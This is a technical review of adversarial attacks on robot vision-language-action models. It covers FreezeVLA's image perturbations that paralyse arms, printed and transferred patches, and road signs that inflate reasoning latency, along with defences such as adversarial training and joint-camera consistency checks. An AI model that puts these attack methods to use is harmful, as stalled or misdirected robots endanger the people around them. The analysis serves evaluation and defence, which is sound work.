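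Rewording raised the average success rate on all three models. On SpatialVLA and the model listed as π₀, it helped more when the starting instructions were random sentences from other datasets than when o3 had written them for the scene. This would make sense if rewording mainly adds variety, which o3's suggestions already have. The results don't show that nonsensical rewordings work better than sensible ones, because Wang and colleagues compare rewording only with no rewording. One could test this by running the same attack with a filter that rejects any swap that changes the meaning, then comparing the two versions on ordinary instructions. The filtered version would probably do at least as well, because its wordings would be closer to what users say.

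## What the experiments found and how far they carry to physical robots

Wang and colleagues tested their attack in simulation on four groups of ten LIBERO tasks. They optimised changes to images from these tasks using one set of instructions, then gave the model each altered image with the task's own instruction, which wasn't in that set. Their attack success rate (ASR) is the share of images that left the model in "a consistent paralysis state".

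The table gives the average ASR, in percent, over the four groups with a perturbation budget of 4/255. The model in the last column is probably π₀-fast.

| Instructions used to make the image | SpatialVLA | OpenVLA | Model listed as π₀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random noise) | 0.0 | 8.3 | 0.0 |
| One | 20.1 | 17.0 | 2.5 |
| 20 random ones | 49.0 | 92.0 | 25.4 |
| 20 random ones, reworded | 65.1 | 93.2 | 54.2 |
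| 20 written by o3 | 70.1 | 93.4 | 49.1 |
| 20 written by o3, reworded (the full attack) | 73.3 | 95.4 | 59.8 |

### Where the gain comes from

Wang and colleagues emphasise how much their attack improves on the attack with one instruction: 53.2 points on SpatialVLA, 78.4 on OpenVLA and 57.3 on the third model. Most of that gain comes from using 20 varied instructions written by o3. The min-max step that then rewords them adds only 3.2, 2.0 and 10.7 points respectively.

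The two smaller gains may be partly luck. Each group of tasks probably had 256 images, because nearly all the percentages for single groups are multiples of 1/256, such as 0.4% (1 in 256). With samples of that size, chance could produce a gap of two or three points between two averages, but almost certainly not one of 10.7. More than half of the 10.7 points comes from one group, LIBERO-Spatial, where rewording raised the ASR from 18.4% to 41.1%. It isn't clear why the model was so hard to freeze on these tasks, since the other two models froze readily.

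Wang and colleagues also varied the number of instructions on SpatialVLA. Increasing it from one to 20 raised the ASR from 20.0% to 65.1% with random instructions and from 22.0% to 73.3% with o3's instructions. Most of the improvement came with the first ten. With a single random instruction, the full method with rewording did no better than the plain attack, which reached 20.1%, so rewording one request repeatedly doesn't replace having several different requests.

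### Noise and the pixel budget

OpenVLA froze on 8.3% of the images with random noise overall, and on 16.2% of those from LIBERO-Spatial, although the paper calls such noise "entirely ineffective". The plain attack with one instruction froze OpenVLA 17.0% of the time, so noise alone could account for about half of those freezes.

The noise may not have caused the freezing either. The comparison has no row for unaltered images, and OpenVLA sometimes stalls without any attack, so the model might have stood still on some of those images anyway. This hardly affects the 95.4% for the full attack, but it makes the weaker results on OpenVLA hard to interpret.

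The attack's success depends heavily on how much the image is allowed to change. On SpatialVLA, a budget of 1/255 froze almost nothing, 4/255 gave the results in the table, and 8/255 and 16/255 both exceeded 95% on average. An attacker who feeds altered images straight into the software could use 8/255, since a change of eight levels in 255 is still hard to see. The steep drop below 4/255 is a problem for attacks that use printed material, because a printer and a camera are unlikely to reproduce differences of a few levels accurately across a whole scene. If most of the pattern is lost, the robot may not freeze.

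### What counts as frozen

Each image is tested with only one new instruction, so an ASR of 73.3% doesn't show how many instructions a single image can block. Perhaps 73.3% of the images work against every instruction and the rest against none, or perhaps every image works against roughly three instructions in four. The attack is equally likely to succeed on the first instruction in both cases, but the user will probably try again in different words. In the first case, a robot that has frozen once stays frozen. In the second, it has about a 61% chance of responding to at least one of three unrelated instructions. The claim that a frozen robot ignores further commands depends on which case is closer to the truth.

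Wang and colleagues also don't specify a duration for "consistent". In *AttackVLA*, Li and colleagues measure freezing attacks more explicitly, by the share of trials in which the arm stays still throughout. However, the two papers' figures match, so Li and colleagues probably reused Wang and colleagues' results rather than replicating them independently.

FreezeVLA's results on OpenVLA appear a third time in the study by Han and colleagues, who include Xin Wang, the first author of *FreezeVLA*. The table that lists them there defines ASR as the share of runs in which the robot fails its task. The same measurements have therefore been reported under three definitions: the share of images that paralyse the model, the share of trials in which the arm never moves, and the share of tasks that fail.

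These definitions can lead to quite different results, as Han and colleagues' own attack shows. They made patches that push OpenVLA towards taking no action, then measured the share of steps in each run where it took none. When they had access to the model's parameters, their patches made every task fail, but only 82.0% of the steps were "no action". OpenVLA runs at about six steps a second, so the remaining 18% would average roughly one movement a second, although the robot may have stayed completely still in some runs and moved often in others. When they had no access to the parameters, 86.0% of the tasks failed and 67.3% of the steps were "no action".

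Even with no patch in view, 25.0% of OpenVLA's steps counted as "no action". That seems high for a working robot, which suggests that the count includes very small movements. It also makes a single "do nothing" answer weak evidence of an attack. A convincing test of freezing would run the whole decision loop, record how far the arm moves and how long it stays still, and change the instruction partway through.

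### Why stillness might make the attack last

Wang and colleagues argue that a freezing attack keeps working because the robot stays still. Whether an attacker needs the robot to stay still depends on how the image reaches the model.

Someone who controls the image stream, for example through malware on the robot's computer, can send the same altered picture repeatedly. The model then receives identical input even if people walk through the room or someone pushes the arm aside. Because the attacker keeps resending the picture, the attack persists whether or not the robot stays still.

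Stillness matters if the attacker adds a fixed pattern to live images. FreezeVLA optimises its pattern for one scene, so the robot has to be in the right position when the attack starts and stay there. The obvious time to attack is between tasks, when the arm rests in a standard pose and the camera's view of the table is much the same each time. Attacking while the arm is reaching for an object would be harder, because the view keeps changing.

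A slight movement of a real camera is probably a bigger threat to the attack than poor lighting. In the crude weighted-sum model from earlier, flickering sensor noise would do little because random changes mostly cancel. But if the camera moves enough to shift the picture by one pixel, the weights that suit the scene shift too, and the pattern no longer lines up with them. If neighbouring weights were unrelated, the pattern would then have no more effect than noise. Real models are less sensitive to such shifts because neighbouring pixels influence them in similar ways.

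The other half of the argument, that attacks causing wrong movements soon defeat themselves, doesn't hold for patches, though it is plausible for a faint pattern made for one view. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) made each patch using only the first 40 images of a run that could last 220 to 520 steps, then left it in place for the rest of the run. Between 72% and 90% of the simulated tasks failed, depending on the group, even though the patches were designed to make the arm's path more irregular, which kept changing the scene.

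The comparison isn't quite fair to freezing attacks, because making a task fail is easier than keeping an arm still. A patch that works for two seconds can make the robot drop the carrot, and the task may fail even if the model behaves normally afterwards. A freezing attack has to succeed on nearly every pass, because the arm can move on any pass where the attack fails. Keeping the arm still makes later passes easier to attack, but FreezeVLA does not measure by how much.

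### Attacking a model without its parameters

FreezeVLA needs the target model's parameters and has not been tested physically, and Wang and colleagues name both as limitations. Several studies from 2026 attempt attacks without the model's parameters, all using patches.

Han and colleagues query the model directly with pictures containing slightly different patches, see which ones bring the predicted action closer to the target, and adjust the patch accordingly. By default this takes 100 rounds of 2,048 queries. A robot making six decisions a second would need at least nine and a half hours to process them all. The attacker must also be able to feed chosen images into the model, which requires much more access than watching a robot from across the room, though owning the same product might provide it.

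The alternative is to make the patch on one model and hope that it works on another. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *One Patch, Many Policies*, made their patch on FastWAM, a "world action model", which is a robot model that also uses predictions of how the scene will change. Pang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation*, made their patches on the public vision-language model from which the developers had trained the robot's model, without using a robot model themselves. *VLA-Hijack* makes the patch resemble a robot arm, so that the model misjudges where the robot's own arm is.

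The table gives the percentage of simulated tasks that failed. The middle column is important because any patch covers part of the scene and can confuse the robot. The patch in that column is an ordinary picture for Han and colleagues and random noise for the others.

| Attack and target | No patch | Ordinary or random patch | Optimised patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues, OpenVLA | 23.5 | 39.5 | 86.0 |
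| Han and colleagues, π₀-fast | 14.5 | 20.8 | 100.0 |
| Liu and colleagues, π₀ | 7.0 | 23.8 | 75.8 |
| Liu and colleagues, OpenVLA-OFT | 3.8 | 12.5 | 50.8 |
| Pang and colleagues, OpenVLA | 31.3 | 51.0 | 66.8 |
| Pang and colleagues, π₀.₅ | 3.4 | 5.4 | 6.4 |
| *VLA-Hijack*, 11 unseen models | 12.7 | 15.1 | 61.6 |

In Pang and colleagues' tests on OpenVLA, random noise accounted for more than half of the damage. The average for *VLA-Hijack* combines widely varying results. Its patch nearly always defeated other versions of OpenVLA, but CronusVLA, which has a different design, failed only about 21% of the time with the patch, compared with 8% without one.

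The rows for π₀ and π₀.₅ bear on whether flow-matching models resist attack. Pang and colleagues suggest that π₀.₅ withstood their patch partly because it builds its movements in many small corrections, which smooth out the disturbance. But π₀ works the same way, and Liu and colleagues made it fail three times in four with a patch made on another model. They put a 25 cm square patch under the object the robot had to handle, whereas Pang and colleagues placed theirs at random and covered 5% of the image. Position clearly mattered, because π₀ still completed 50% to 77% of its tasks when Liu and colleagues' patch lay elsewhere on the table. Pang and colleagues also suggest that training changed π₀.₅ too much for a patch made on the original model to work, which seems more convincing.

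These transferred patches show that an attacker can disrupt an unfamiliar model, but not that the attacker can freeze it. Liu and colleagues push the model's internal state as far as possible from its normal value, and any wrong action that results counts as success. In tasks with two objects, they put the patch under the second one. In 87% to 90% of the failed runs, the robot handled the first object correctly and then failed at the second. A freezing patch has to produce one particular outcome and keep producing it, which is presumably harder on a model that the attacker has never queried.

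### Trials on physical arms

A printed patch has to work from different angles and distances, in changing light, and after printing has altered its colours. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) defines the goal as one patch that works across time, viewpoints and scenes. Attackers usually pursue this by randomly rotating the patch, distorting it and changing its brightness during optimisation, so that it can't depend on one exact appearance. This applies the idea of optimising over many instructions to viewing conditions.

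In *AttackVLA*, Li and colleagues ran 200 trials on a Franka arm controlled by π₀-fast, using three attacks that did not include FreezeVLA. One was TMA, an older method that steers the model towards a fixed action. When they printed the TMA patch from their simulations and put it in the scene, 42.5% of the tasks failed. In the failure they illustrate, the arm went out of control and hit a rubbish can.

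That figure may be weak evidence of the patch's effect, because they give no failure rate for the same model without the patch. The nearest comparison is with versions of π₀-fast that they had trained to contain a hidden trigger, which failed in 40% of trials when the trigger was absent. If the ordinary model was no more reliable, the printed patch barely changed the failure rate.

Li and colleagues also report a "static" success rate of 20% for TabVLA on the physical arm, but this shouldn't count as evidence of freezing. TabVLA is a backdoor attack, in which the attacker tampers with the training data so that a chosen object later triggers a chosen response. Here a blue cube made the gripper open, and the arm dropped a piece of fried chicken after carrying it halfway, so it wasn't static throughout.

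*Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization* (2026) reports a better-controlled physical test, though of a different effect. An SO-101 arm running a version of GR00T had to pick up a toy bee, and a printed patch on the wall was meant to make it take a watch instead. Without the patch, the arm picked up the bee in every trial. With it, the arm took the watch in 8 of 15 trials, compared with 4 of 15 for a patch made by an earlier method. The difference between the two methods could easily be chance, but a printed pattern can evidently redirect a real robot at least some of the time.

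Han and colleagues provide the most direct physical evidence for freezing, almost a year after FreezeVLA. Their Franka arm had to put a slice of bread in a basket. It stopped when the printed patch was present, resumed when they removed it, and stopped again when they put it back, which makes an unrelated fault an unlikely explanation. However, they show this for one task and give no success rate for the physical trials. Their figure of 79.3% for "physical" patches comes from tests in the LIBERO simulator, using patches they made with a model trained on real-world data.

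The result also supports a different attack from FreezeVLA. Han and colleagues optimised a visible patch over many images and instructions, whereas Wang and colleagues spread a faint pattern over one whole picture. The bread experiment used a single fixed camera, so the view wouldn't have shifted even if the arm had kept moving. Testing the persistence argument would require mounting a camera on the arm and comparing how long the effect lasts when one attack holds the arm still and another makes it move.

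## Images that delay the decision

An image can also stall a robot by delaying the model's answer until the arm has no movements left to make. Models that generate text before they act are the most vulnerable, because the text can vary in length.

### Why text takes time

A language model generates its output one token at a time, and each token takes another pass through the network, so computing time grows roughly in proportion to the length of the output. The model stops when it outputs an end-of-sequence token or reaches a limit the developer has set. OpenVLA needs only seven tokens for each movement, so a manipulated image can do little to lengthen its output. But many newer VLA models first generate a description of the scene, a plan or the next subtask, and the movement has to wait for that text.

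In *TacitVLA*, Lu, You and colleagues (2026) found that models they had trained on LIBERO and on driving data spent 53% to 70% of each run generating text. *Reasoning-aware Speculative Decoding for Efficient Vision-Language-Action Models in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes driving models whose text is only 15 to 20 tokens long but takes about ten times as long to generate as the planned path that follows it. *VisualThink-VLA* (2026) reports 8.4 seconds per step for a robot model that reasons in text, against 0.37 seconds for its own method, which passes on selected visual information instead.

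An attacker can lengthen a model's text by making the end marker unlikely, the reverse of the attack that freezes SpatialVLA. Tang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *VIDDoS*, did this with a patch in the corner of driving videos, aimed at models that answer questions about them. One part of their objective is

$$L_{\text{stop}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} -\log\big(1-\Pr(\text{end at token } k)\big),$$

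which is close to zero when the model is unlikely to stop within its first *K* tokens. Other parts discourage short answers such as "yes" and push the model towards a long, repetitive text. Computing the patch requires the model's parameters, but the finished patch also works on new videos.

On one set of driving videos, the patch lengthened the average answer of a model called Qwen3-VL from 2 tokens to 395, where the maximum was 512. The paper describes the slowdown as more than 15 times, but its table lists 0.16 seconds without the patch and 15.57 seconds with it, which is nearly 100 times as long. The 15 appears to be the number of seconds added. When Tang and colleagues allowed only faint changes to the pixels, the answer stayed at 2 tokens, so this attack needed a visible patch.

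### Signs that give the model too much to work through

Readable words can have the same effect, and the attacker needs neither the model's parameters nor optimised pixels. Han, Wu and Chen (2026), in *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems*, placed signs in road scenes and measured how long large vision-language models took to decide what a vehicle should do. This attack requires only submitting images and timing the answers. *ChronoPatch* (2026) points out that VLMInferSlow, an earlier black-box method, still needed the model's scores for its output tokens.

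Most text in a scene does not delay the decision. The signs that cause a delay give the model several demanding problems that compete with the simple question of what to do next. Han, Wu and Chen found these signs with an automated search that recombined parts of promising texts. Full answers could take more than 80 seconds, so the search ranked most candidates by the first 32 tokens of the answer. This early score tracked the full answering time fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.73.

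They then tested the four best signs on 3,000 road images that the search hadn't used. The table gives the slowdown, which is the time with a sign divided by the time without one. The last column gives the delay that the slowest 5% of cases exceeded.

| Model | Weakest to strongest sign, road images | Printed sign, one office scene | Added delay, slowest 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-VL | 1.15 to 2.24 times | 4.74 times | over 29.5 s |
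| Qwen3-VL | 1.81 to 3.11 times | 2.06 times | over 69.5 s |
| Gemma3 | 2.25 to 6.96 times | 2.03 times | over 36.7 s |

The highest figure, 6.96, comes from Gemma3, the same model that guided the search for the signs. Han, Wu and Chen therefore treat this result as an upper bound, even though the images were new to the attack. The results for Kimi-VL and Qwen3-VL are a better guide to what would happen on an unfamiliar robot.

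In a smaller comparison on 100 images, a paragraph of harmless text changed the answering time by no more than 4%, so the slowdown depends on the sign's content. In the same comparison, one sign slowed Gemma3 by a factor of 16.75, although no sign averaged more than 6.96 on the full set. The two figures are averaged differently, but the gap also suggests that the effect depends heavily on the scene.

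For the physical test, the researchers printed a sign on A3 paper and stood it about 1.9 metres from a camera on a small robotic vehicle. They repeated each measurement three times. Help Net Security's *An AI overthinking attack can tie a robot up* notes that the robot never moved, so the test shows only a delayed answer to a live camera image, not a delayed turn or a collision. Kimi-VL slowed down more in the office than its average slowdown with any sign on the road images. Because the test used only one office scene, this is weak evidence that printing makes the attack stronger.

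These models were also slow to begin with. In one example, a model took 8.2 seconds to produce 115 tokens with harmless text in view. An optimised sign increased both figures about sixfold, to 47.7 seconds and 714 tokens. A model that normally needs eight seconds can't steer a moving car from one frame to the next. It could set a plan for a faster controller to follow, and the harm from a delay would then depend on what that controller does while it waits.

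### Capping the work

A latency attack adds computation, whereas action freezing need not. An empty answer from SpatialVLA should even take less computing than a normal one.

Gu and colleagues propose defending against latency attacks with a work budget, which limits how many items a computationally intensive stage may process. The limit has to apply before that stage runs. Many object detectors, for instance, propose thousands of boxes and then run a filter that compares them and removes duplicates. Some attacks flood this filter with false boxes. In one evaluation discussed in the survey, lowering the number of boxes allowed to leave the filter from 300 to 10 brought the count under attack almost back to normal. But the filter had already processed all the candidates, so the limit protected only the next stage. Limiting what enters a stage does bound that stage's work. In software that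 tracks objects from frame to frame, such a limit cut tracking time under attack from 139.9 to 12.6 milliseconds.

For text generation, the two kinds of cap are equivalent because each output token takes one step of work. A hard token limit therefore bounds the time spent generating, but not the time the model first needs to process the image and instruction. Asking for a short answer is no substitute for a hard limit, since the developer's prompt in the road-sign tests already asked for a single sentence.

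A cap also has drawbacks. *Fewer Tokens, More Answers* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about driving, warns that a model can use up its whole allowance on preliminary text and stop before it gives the required answer. A robot would then not move at all, rather than move late. Han, Wu and Chen suggest switching to a smaller model or a shorter form of answer as the limit approaches, and watching the first tokens for signs of a long answer. They tested neither suggestion. Help Net Security writes that the defence "costs almost nothing", which is fair for the cap itself. It is harder to give the robot something safe and useful to do once the cap takes effect. Gu and colleagues add that a fixed cap cuts off legitimate answers to difficult questions.

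Another option is to stop the robot's movements from depending on its reasoning text. Lu and colleagues trained a model to generate this text but hid it from the part that produces movements. The model succeeded about as often as one that waits for its text, with up to 3.4 times lower latency. For tasks that need no memory of earlier steps, the robot can skip the text, so there is nothing for a sign to lengthen. Where the text serves as memory, the model generates it while the arm carries out the current chunk of movements, and the next chunk is late only if the text takes longer than those movements. A sign might still cause such a delay, but the study didn't include attacks.

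### When a slow model becomes a failed system

A large slowdown in one part of a system may hardly matter to the whole. Suppose a run normally takes time *T*, a fraction *f* of which goes to the stage under attack, and the attack makes that stage *A* times slower. If the stages run one after another, Gu and colleagues calculate the slowdown of the whole run as

$$A_{\text{whole}} = 1 + f(A-1),$$

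and the run misses a deadline *D* only if

$$A > 1 + \frac{D/T - 1}{f}.$$

Lu and colleagues measured text as taking 53% to 70% of the run, so an image that tripled the time for text would make the whole run 2.1 to 2.4 times slower. If the deadline were twice the normal run time, an attack would have to make the text stage more than 2.4 times slower at the 70% share, and more than 2.9 times slower at 53%, to cause a missed deadline. Slowing a stage that takes a small share of the run has much less effect on the total. SlowTrack, an attack on object tracking for self-driving cars, made the tracking stage 454 times slower on average but the whole camera pipeline only 28 times slower.

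In Gu and colleagues' account, the first things to check are how much of the running time the attacked step takes up and how much time is left before the deadline. The attack must also reach the required slowdown before it hits a limit, such as the maximum length of an answer. If a cap or timeout comes first, the robot gets a truncated answer or none, and the failure is no longer a delay.

Delays can also accumulate. Tang and colleagues simulated a driving system that finishes each request before it starts the next. If such a system took a picture every two seconds but needed three seconds for each answer, the first answer would come three seconds after its picture and the tenth twelve seconds after its picture. Software that skips to the newest picture avoids this buildup. When several robots share a computer, an attack on one can also delay the others.

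The effect of a delay also depends on what the system does with a late result. In a driving simulation, SlowTrack caused crashes in about 95% of runs, but a car that stopped safely whenever its perception was late would go out of service instead of crashing. Stopping may also be the safest response for a robot arm, but it would still stall the arm.

### How long a chunk of movements lasts

Action chunks give a robot some protection from delay, because the arm can carry out one chunk while the model computes the next. *DynamicVLA* (Xie, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives enough detail to work out when this protection fails. Its model, built to handle moving objects, predicts chunks of 20 movements at 25 steps per second, so each chunk covers 0.8 seconds. Computing a chunk takes 0.226 seconds, or about 6 steps, and the model starts each chunk as soon as it finishes the last.

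By the time a chunk is ready, its first 6 movements are out of date, and the software discards them. The remaining 14 have to last until the next chunk arrives 6 steps later, which they easily do. In general, if a chunk has *n* movements and takes *m* steps to compute, the arm never has to wait as long as *n* − *m* is at least *m*, or

$$n \ge 2m.$$

With 20 movements, the condition holds up to a latency of 10 steps, so the robot begins to wait when the model takes more than 10/6, or about 1.67, times as long as usual. With the unrounded latency of 0.226 seconds, the figure is 1.77. The table extends the calculation to larger slowdowns.

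| Slowdown | Steps to compute a chunk | Movements still usable | Steps of waiting before the next chunk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 14 | 0 |
| 1.67 times | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 2 times | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| 3 times | 18 | 2 | 16 |
| 3.33 times | 20 | 0 | the arm never moves |

At 3.33 times, every movement has expired before the chunk is ready, so the software discards the whole chunk. The arm stands still even though the model keeps producing sensible movements. A robot that carried out expired movements would keep moving, but its movements would be based on a scene that might have changed.

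Xie and colleagues tested part of this range in simulation by adding a delay after each computation. The model normally completed 47.06% of its tasks. This rate was the same with 2 or 4 extra steps, then fell to 44.44% with 6 and 41.94% with 8. The drop begins where the formula predicts, but the identical results at 0, 2 and 4 extra steps are surprising, since a longer delay makes the arm act on older images and should change at least a few results. With 8 extra steps, the arm would be waiting for 8 of every 14 steps, yet its completion rate fell by only about five percentage points. Brief pauses are evidently far less harmful than a lasting stall. The longest delay tested was well below the 20 steps at which the arm would no longer move.

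The road-sign results can serve only to illustrate these thresholds. The strongest sign slowed Kimi-VL by 2.24 times and Qwen3-VL by 3.11 times, and either slowdown would make a robot with DynamicVLA's timing stop and start. Gemma3's slowdown of 6.96 times would hold the robot still. But these slowdowns were measured on other models, and a sign would probably not slow DynamicVLA at all, because it generates no text before it acts. A model that does generate text usually has a longer latency, and may need longer chunks to keep moving even without an attack.

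The effect of a delay depends on the task as well as the timing. *VLALagBench* (2026), a benchmark for the effects of delay, notes that existing tests reveal little about how latency affects success. Xie and colleagues explain that tasks with stationary objects mostly hide the problem, because the scene is still the same when the answer arrives. A can rolling across a table, however, may be out of reach by the time the robot's arm moves.

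## Detecting or withstanding the manipulated image

A developer can try to stop an image from freezing the arm by making the model less sensitive to altered images or by adding a check that detects the alteration. Researchers have built both kinds of defence, and some of these defences have worked on physical robots, but the researchers tested them mostly on visible patches and not on FreezeVLA. Wang and colleagues didn't test any defences either, so we can only infer how well these would prevent a freeze.

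### Training the encoder on attacked images

In adversarial training, a model learns from attacked images as well as ordinary ones. Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, applied this to OpenVLA's vision encoder alone. They first built a patch attack called EDPA, which pushes the encoder's output for a picture as far as possible from its normal value and disturbs its match with the instruction. They then trained the encoder to resist such patches, using the objective

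$$\min_{E}\;\tfrac12\,\|E(v)-E_0(v)\|^2+\tfrac12\,\|E(v\oplus\delta)-E_0(v)\|^2.$$

*E*₀ is the original encoder, *E* is the one being trained, *v* is a clean picture, and *v* ⊕ δ is the same picture with a patch δ pasted in. The first term keeps the output for clean pictures as it was. The second pulls the output for the patched picture towards the original output for the clean one. The language model therefore keeps getting the kind of input it already handles and needs no retraining. The patch changes throughout training and restarts from random noise every 1,000 steps, so that the encoder doesn't just learn to ignore one patch.

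The table shows the percentage of simulated tasks that failed, averaged over the four LIBERO groups. Each patch covered 5% of the picture. UADA and UPA are older attacks that the training didn't use. UADA pushes the predicted action away from the correct one, and UPA disturbs the direction in which the hand moves.

| Patch in view | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.3 | 26.8 |
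| Random noise | 46.7 | 27.2 |
| EDPA | 100.0 | 65.8 |
| UADA | 97.4 | 78.3 |
| UPA | 97.4 | 61.4 |

After training, a random patch hardly affected OpenVLA, but the model still failed about two tasks in three with an EDPA patch in view. That average covers a wide range, with failure rates of 39.4% in LIBERO-Spatial and 91.2% in LIBERO-Long, which has the longest tasks. A patch sometimes covers an object the robot needs, and the second term then trains the encoder to describe something that isn't visible. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this could harm the encoder.

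### Adding robustness learned on another task

Repeating this training for every new task is expensive. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as a Transferable Skill*, found that a model can reuse the result of training on a different task. They take the encoder of a model for task A, train it on attacked images, and subtract its old parameters from its new ones. They then add the difference to the encoder of a model for task B:

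$$\theta_B^{\text{new}}=\theta_B+\big(\theta_A^{\text{robust}}-\theta_A\big).$$

If the training raised one parameter of A's encoder from 0.50 to 0.53, the same parameter in B's encoder also goes up by 0.03, whatever its value was. This makes sense only if both encoders have the same architecture and the same starting parameters, so that a given parameter does a similar job in each. The rest of B's model is unchanged, and nobody has to make attacked images for task B.

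Averaging the updates from two tasks can produce a smaller update if they point in different directions. For example, two arrows of length 10 at right angles have an average about 7 long. The two updates in the study were nearly at right angles (their cosine was 0.09), so their average had a length of 7.8, against 10.6 for a typical single update. Zhang and colleagues therefore stretch the average to 10.6.

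They tested this on OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA with two cameras, with an EDPA patch in each camera's view. On LIBERO-Goal, the undefended model completed 22.2% of its tasks. One borrowed update raised this to 87.2%, the plain average of two updates raised it to 76.6%, and the stretched average raised it to 95.4%. Training directly on the target tasks was only slightly better, at 96.2%.

Those patches were made for the undefended model, which makes the defence look stronger than it is. When Zhang and colleagues optimised new patches against the defended model, success fell from 95.4% to 81.2% on LIBERO-Goal and from 79.4% to 46.6% on LIBERO-Long. The lower figures better indicate what happens when the attacker has a copy of the defended model.

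On a physical PiPER arm running π₀, a printed patch cut average success over four tasks from 68.0% to 20.3%. The borrowed updates raised it to 45.8%, and training on each task directly raised it to 48.5%. With 100 trials per task in each condition, chance can't explain the improvement. The study gives no physical results for the defended models without a patch, so the defense's effect on the arm's ordinary work is unknown. In simulation, the defense sometimes lowered success when there was no attack, as when π₀'s success on LIBERO-Long fell from 81.0% to 75.8%.

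### Would this training prevent a freeze?

The training objective involves only the encoder's output, not actions, and FreezeVLA also has to work through the encoder, so in principle the training could protect against freezing as well as wrong movements. But an encoder could learn to discount a garish square like EDPA's and remain just as sensitive to FreezeVLA's faint pattern across the whole scene.

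Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that the protection can be narrow. With updates learned from EDPA patches, OpenVLA completed 59.2% of LIBERO-Goal tasks under EDPA but only 2.0% under AGSD, an attack on the model's attention. With updates from another training method, SARF, it completed 71.8% under AGSD. Xu and colleagues' training helped against two attacks that were not used in it, so protection sometimes carries over, but I would not count on it for an alteration as different as FreezeVLA's.

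A more direct remedy would be to train on faint changes to the whole image. FARE, a method for the image classifier CLIP, does this with an objective much like Xu and colleagues'. Fu and Zhang (2026), in *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models*, list its results on nine sets of pictures. With changes of up to 1/255, a quarter of FreezeVLA's usual limit, FARE raised average accuracy only from 2.4% to 17.8%, while accuracy on unaltered pictures fell substantially, from 59.6% to 46.6%.

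Freezing may be easier to prevent than misclassification, though. If training made SpatialVLA's encoder respond a quarter as strongly to faint patterns, an attack at 4/255 would do roughly what one at 1/255 does now, which is almost nothing. This argument is rough and needs testing on a robot model. Kalra, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?*, attacked five imitation-learning methods with whole-image patterns but left adversarial training for future work.

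### Comparing the picture with the joints

An altered image can't change what the sensors in a robot's joints measure. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (Wang, Xu and Li, 2026) uses those measurements to check the image. They noticed that patches that work across many tasks tend to distort the encoder's representation of the robot. Some patches make the encoder produce output resembling a second arm, while others suppress its output for the real one.

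For each frame, the detector first calculates where the wrist, palm and gripper should appear, using the joint readings, the manufacturer's 3D model of the arm and the camera's calibrated position. It then marks the tiles where those parts should be. Tiles are the small squares into which the encoder divides the picture.

Next, the software estimates where the arm is according to the encoder's output. It compares each tile with typical robot tiles and typical background tiles from 1,000 clean training frames per group of tasks. The more a tile resembles the robot rather than the background, the larger its weight *w*, and the weights of all the tiles add up to 1. The inconsistency score is

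$$D=\sqrt{\sum_k w_k\,d_k^2},$$

where *d*ₖ is the distance from tile *k* to the nearest tile where the arm should be. If all the weight lies in the expected area, *D* is zero. If a patch eight tiles away attracts a quarter of the weight, *D* is √(0.25 × 64), or 4.

The software reports an attack when *D* exceeds a threshold. Wang, Xu and Li set the threshold without using any attacks. They pasted random noise into clean images and chose a value that flagged fewer than 5% of them. On average, the detector caught 97.8% of attacked frames and wrongly flagged 1.7% of clean frames for OpenVLA; for π₀, the figures were 93.8% and 0.9%. At six frames a second, a 1.7% false-alarm rate means about one false alarm every ten seconds, if the errors are independent.

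Such an alarm doesn't stop the robot. The software finds the tiles outside the arm's expected area that contribute most to *D*. It hides the worst one from the rest of the encoder, recalculates *D*, and repeats this until *D* falls below the threshold or the number of hidden tiles reaches a limit. The model then chooses an action from the remaining tiles.

In simulation, this defence raised OpenVLA's average success with an EDPA patch in view from under 1% to 62%, close to the 68% it achieved without a patch. Leaving the defence on in clean scenes didn't lower that 68%. On a physical WidowX arm, OpenVLA put a yellow duck in a blue bowl in 19 of 20 trials without a patch, 5 of 20 with one, and 16 of 20 with both the patch and the defence. An attacker who knows how a detector works may adapt the image to evade it, but in these tests the patches that evaded detection lost most of their effect.

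### Would the check catch a frozen arm?

Wang, Xu and Li didn't test their detector against action freezing. The detector compares positions within a single frame, so it doesn't need the arm to move. An arm that has stopped short of the carrot still has joint readings and a place in the picture. Stillness alone never raises the alarm, because *D* stays low as long as the picture and the joints agree, however long the arm stands there.

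Detection therefore depends on whether FreezeVLA's pattern disturbs the encoder's output for the robot. The attack's objective only makes the freeze token more likely, so it doesn't require that disturbance. Wang, Xu and Li concede that an attack can escape their check if it changes how the model represents objects but leaves the robot's representation intact. But FreezeVLA's pattern covers every tile, including those that show the arm, and nothing in the optimisation keeps the encoder's output for those tiles unchanged. Detection is plausible, and measuring *D* on FreezeVLA's images would show whether it works.

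Hiding tiles is much less likely to help. When the few tiles containing a patch are hidden, the model can still use the rest of the scene, but FreezeVLA's pattern is in every tile. Hiding only the tiles that raise *D* could stop the alarm while leaving most of the pattern in place, and hiding every tile would leave the model with no picture. Against a freeze, the detector would be more useful as an alarm that hands control to something else.

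Even then, the alarm wouldn't prove an attack, because a camera knocked a few degrees out of position also raises *D*. The check also relies on genuine joint readings, and malware that can replace the camera's images might be able to change those too.

### Covering or filtering the picture

*CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) offers a guarantee against patches of limited size. The software covers one area of the picture, computes an action, and then checks that covering any second area hardly changes the action. One of the second masks must hide the whole patch, so an action that passes is close to one the model would choose without seeing the patch. This could work against a freezing patch that is small enough, but FreezeVLA's pattern covers the whole picture, so masking it would hide the whole scene.

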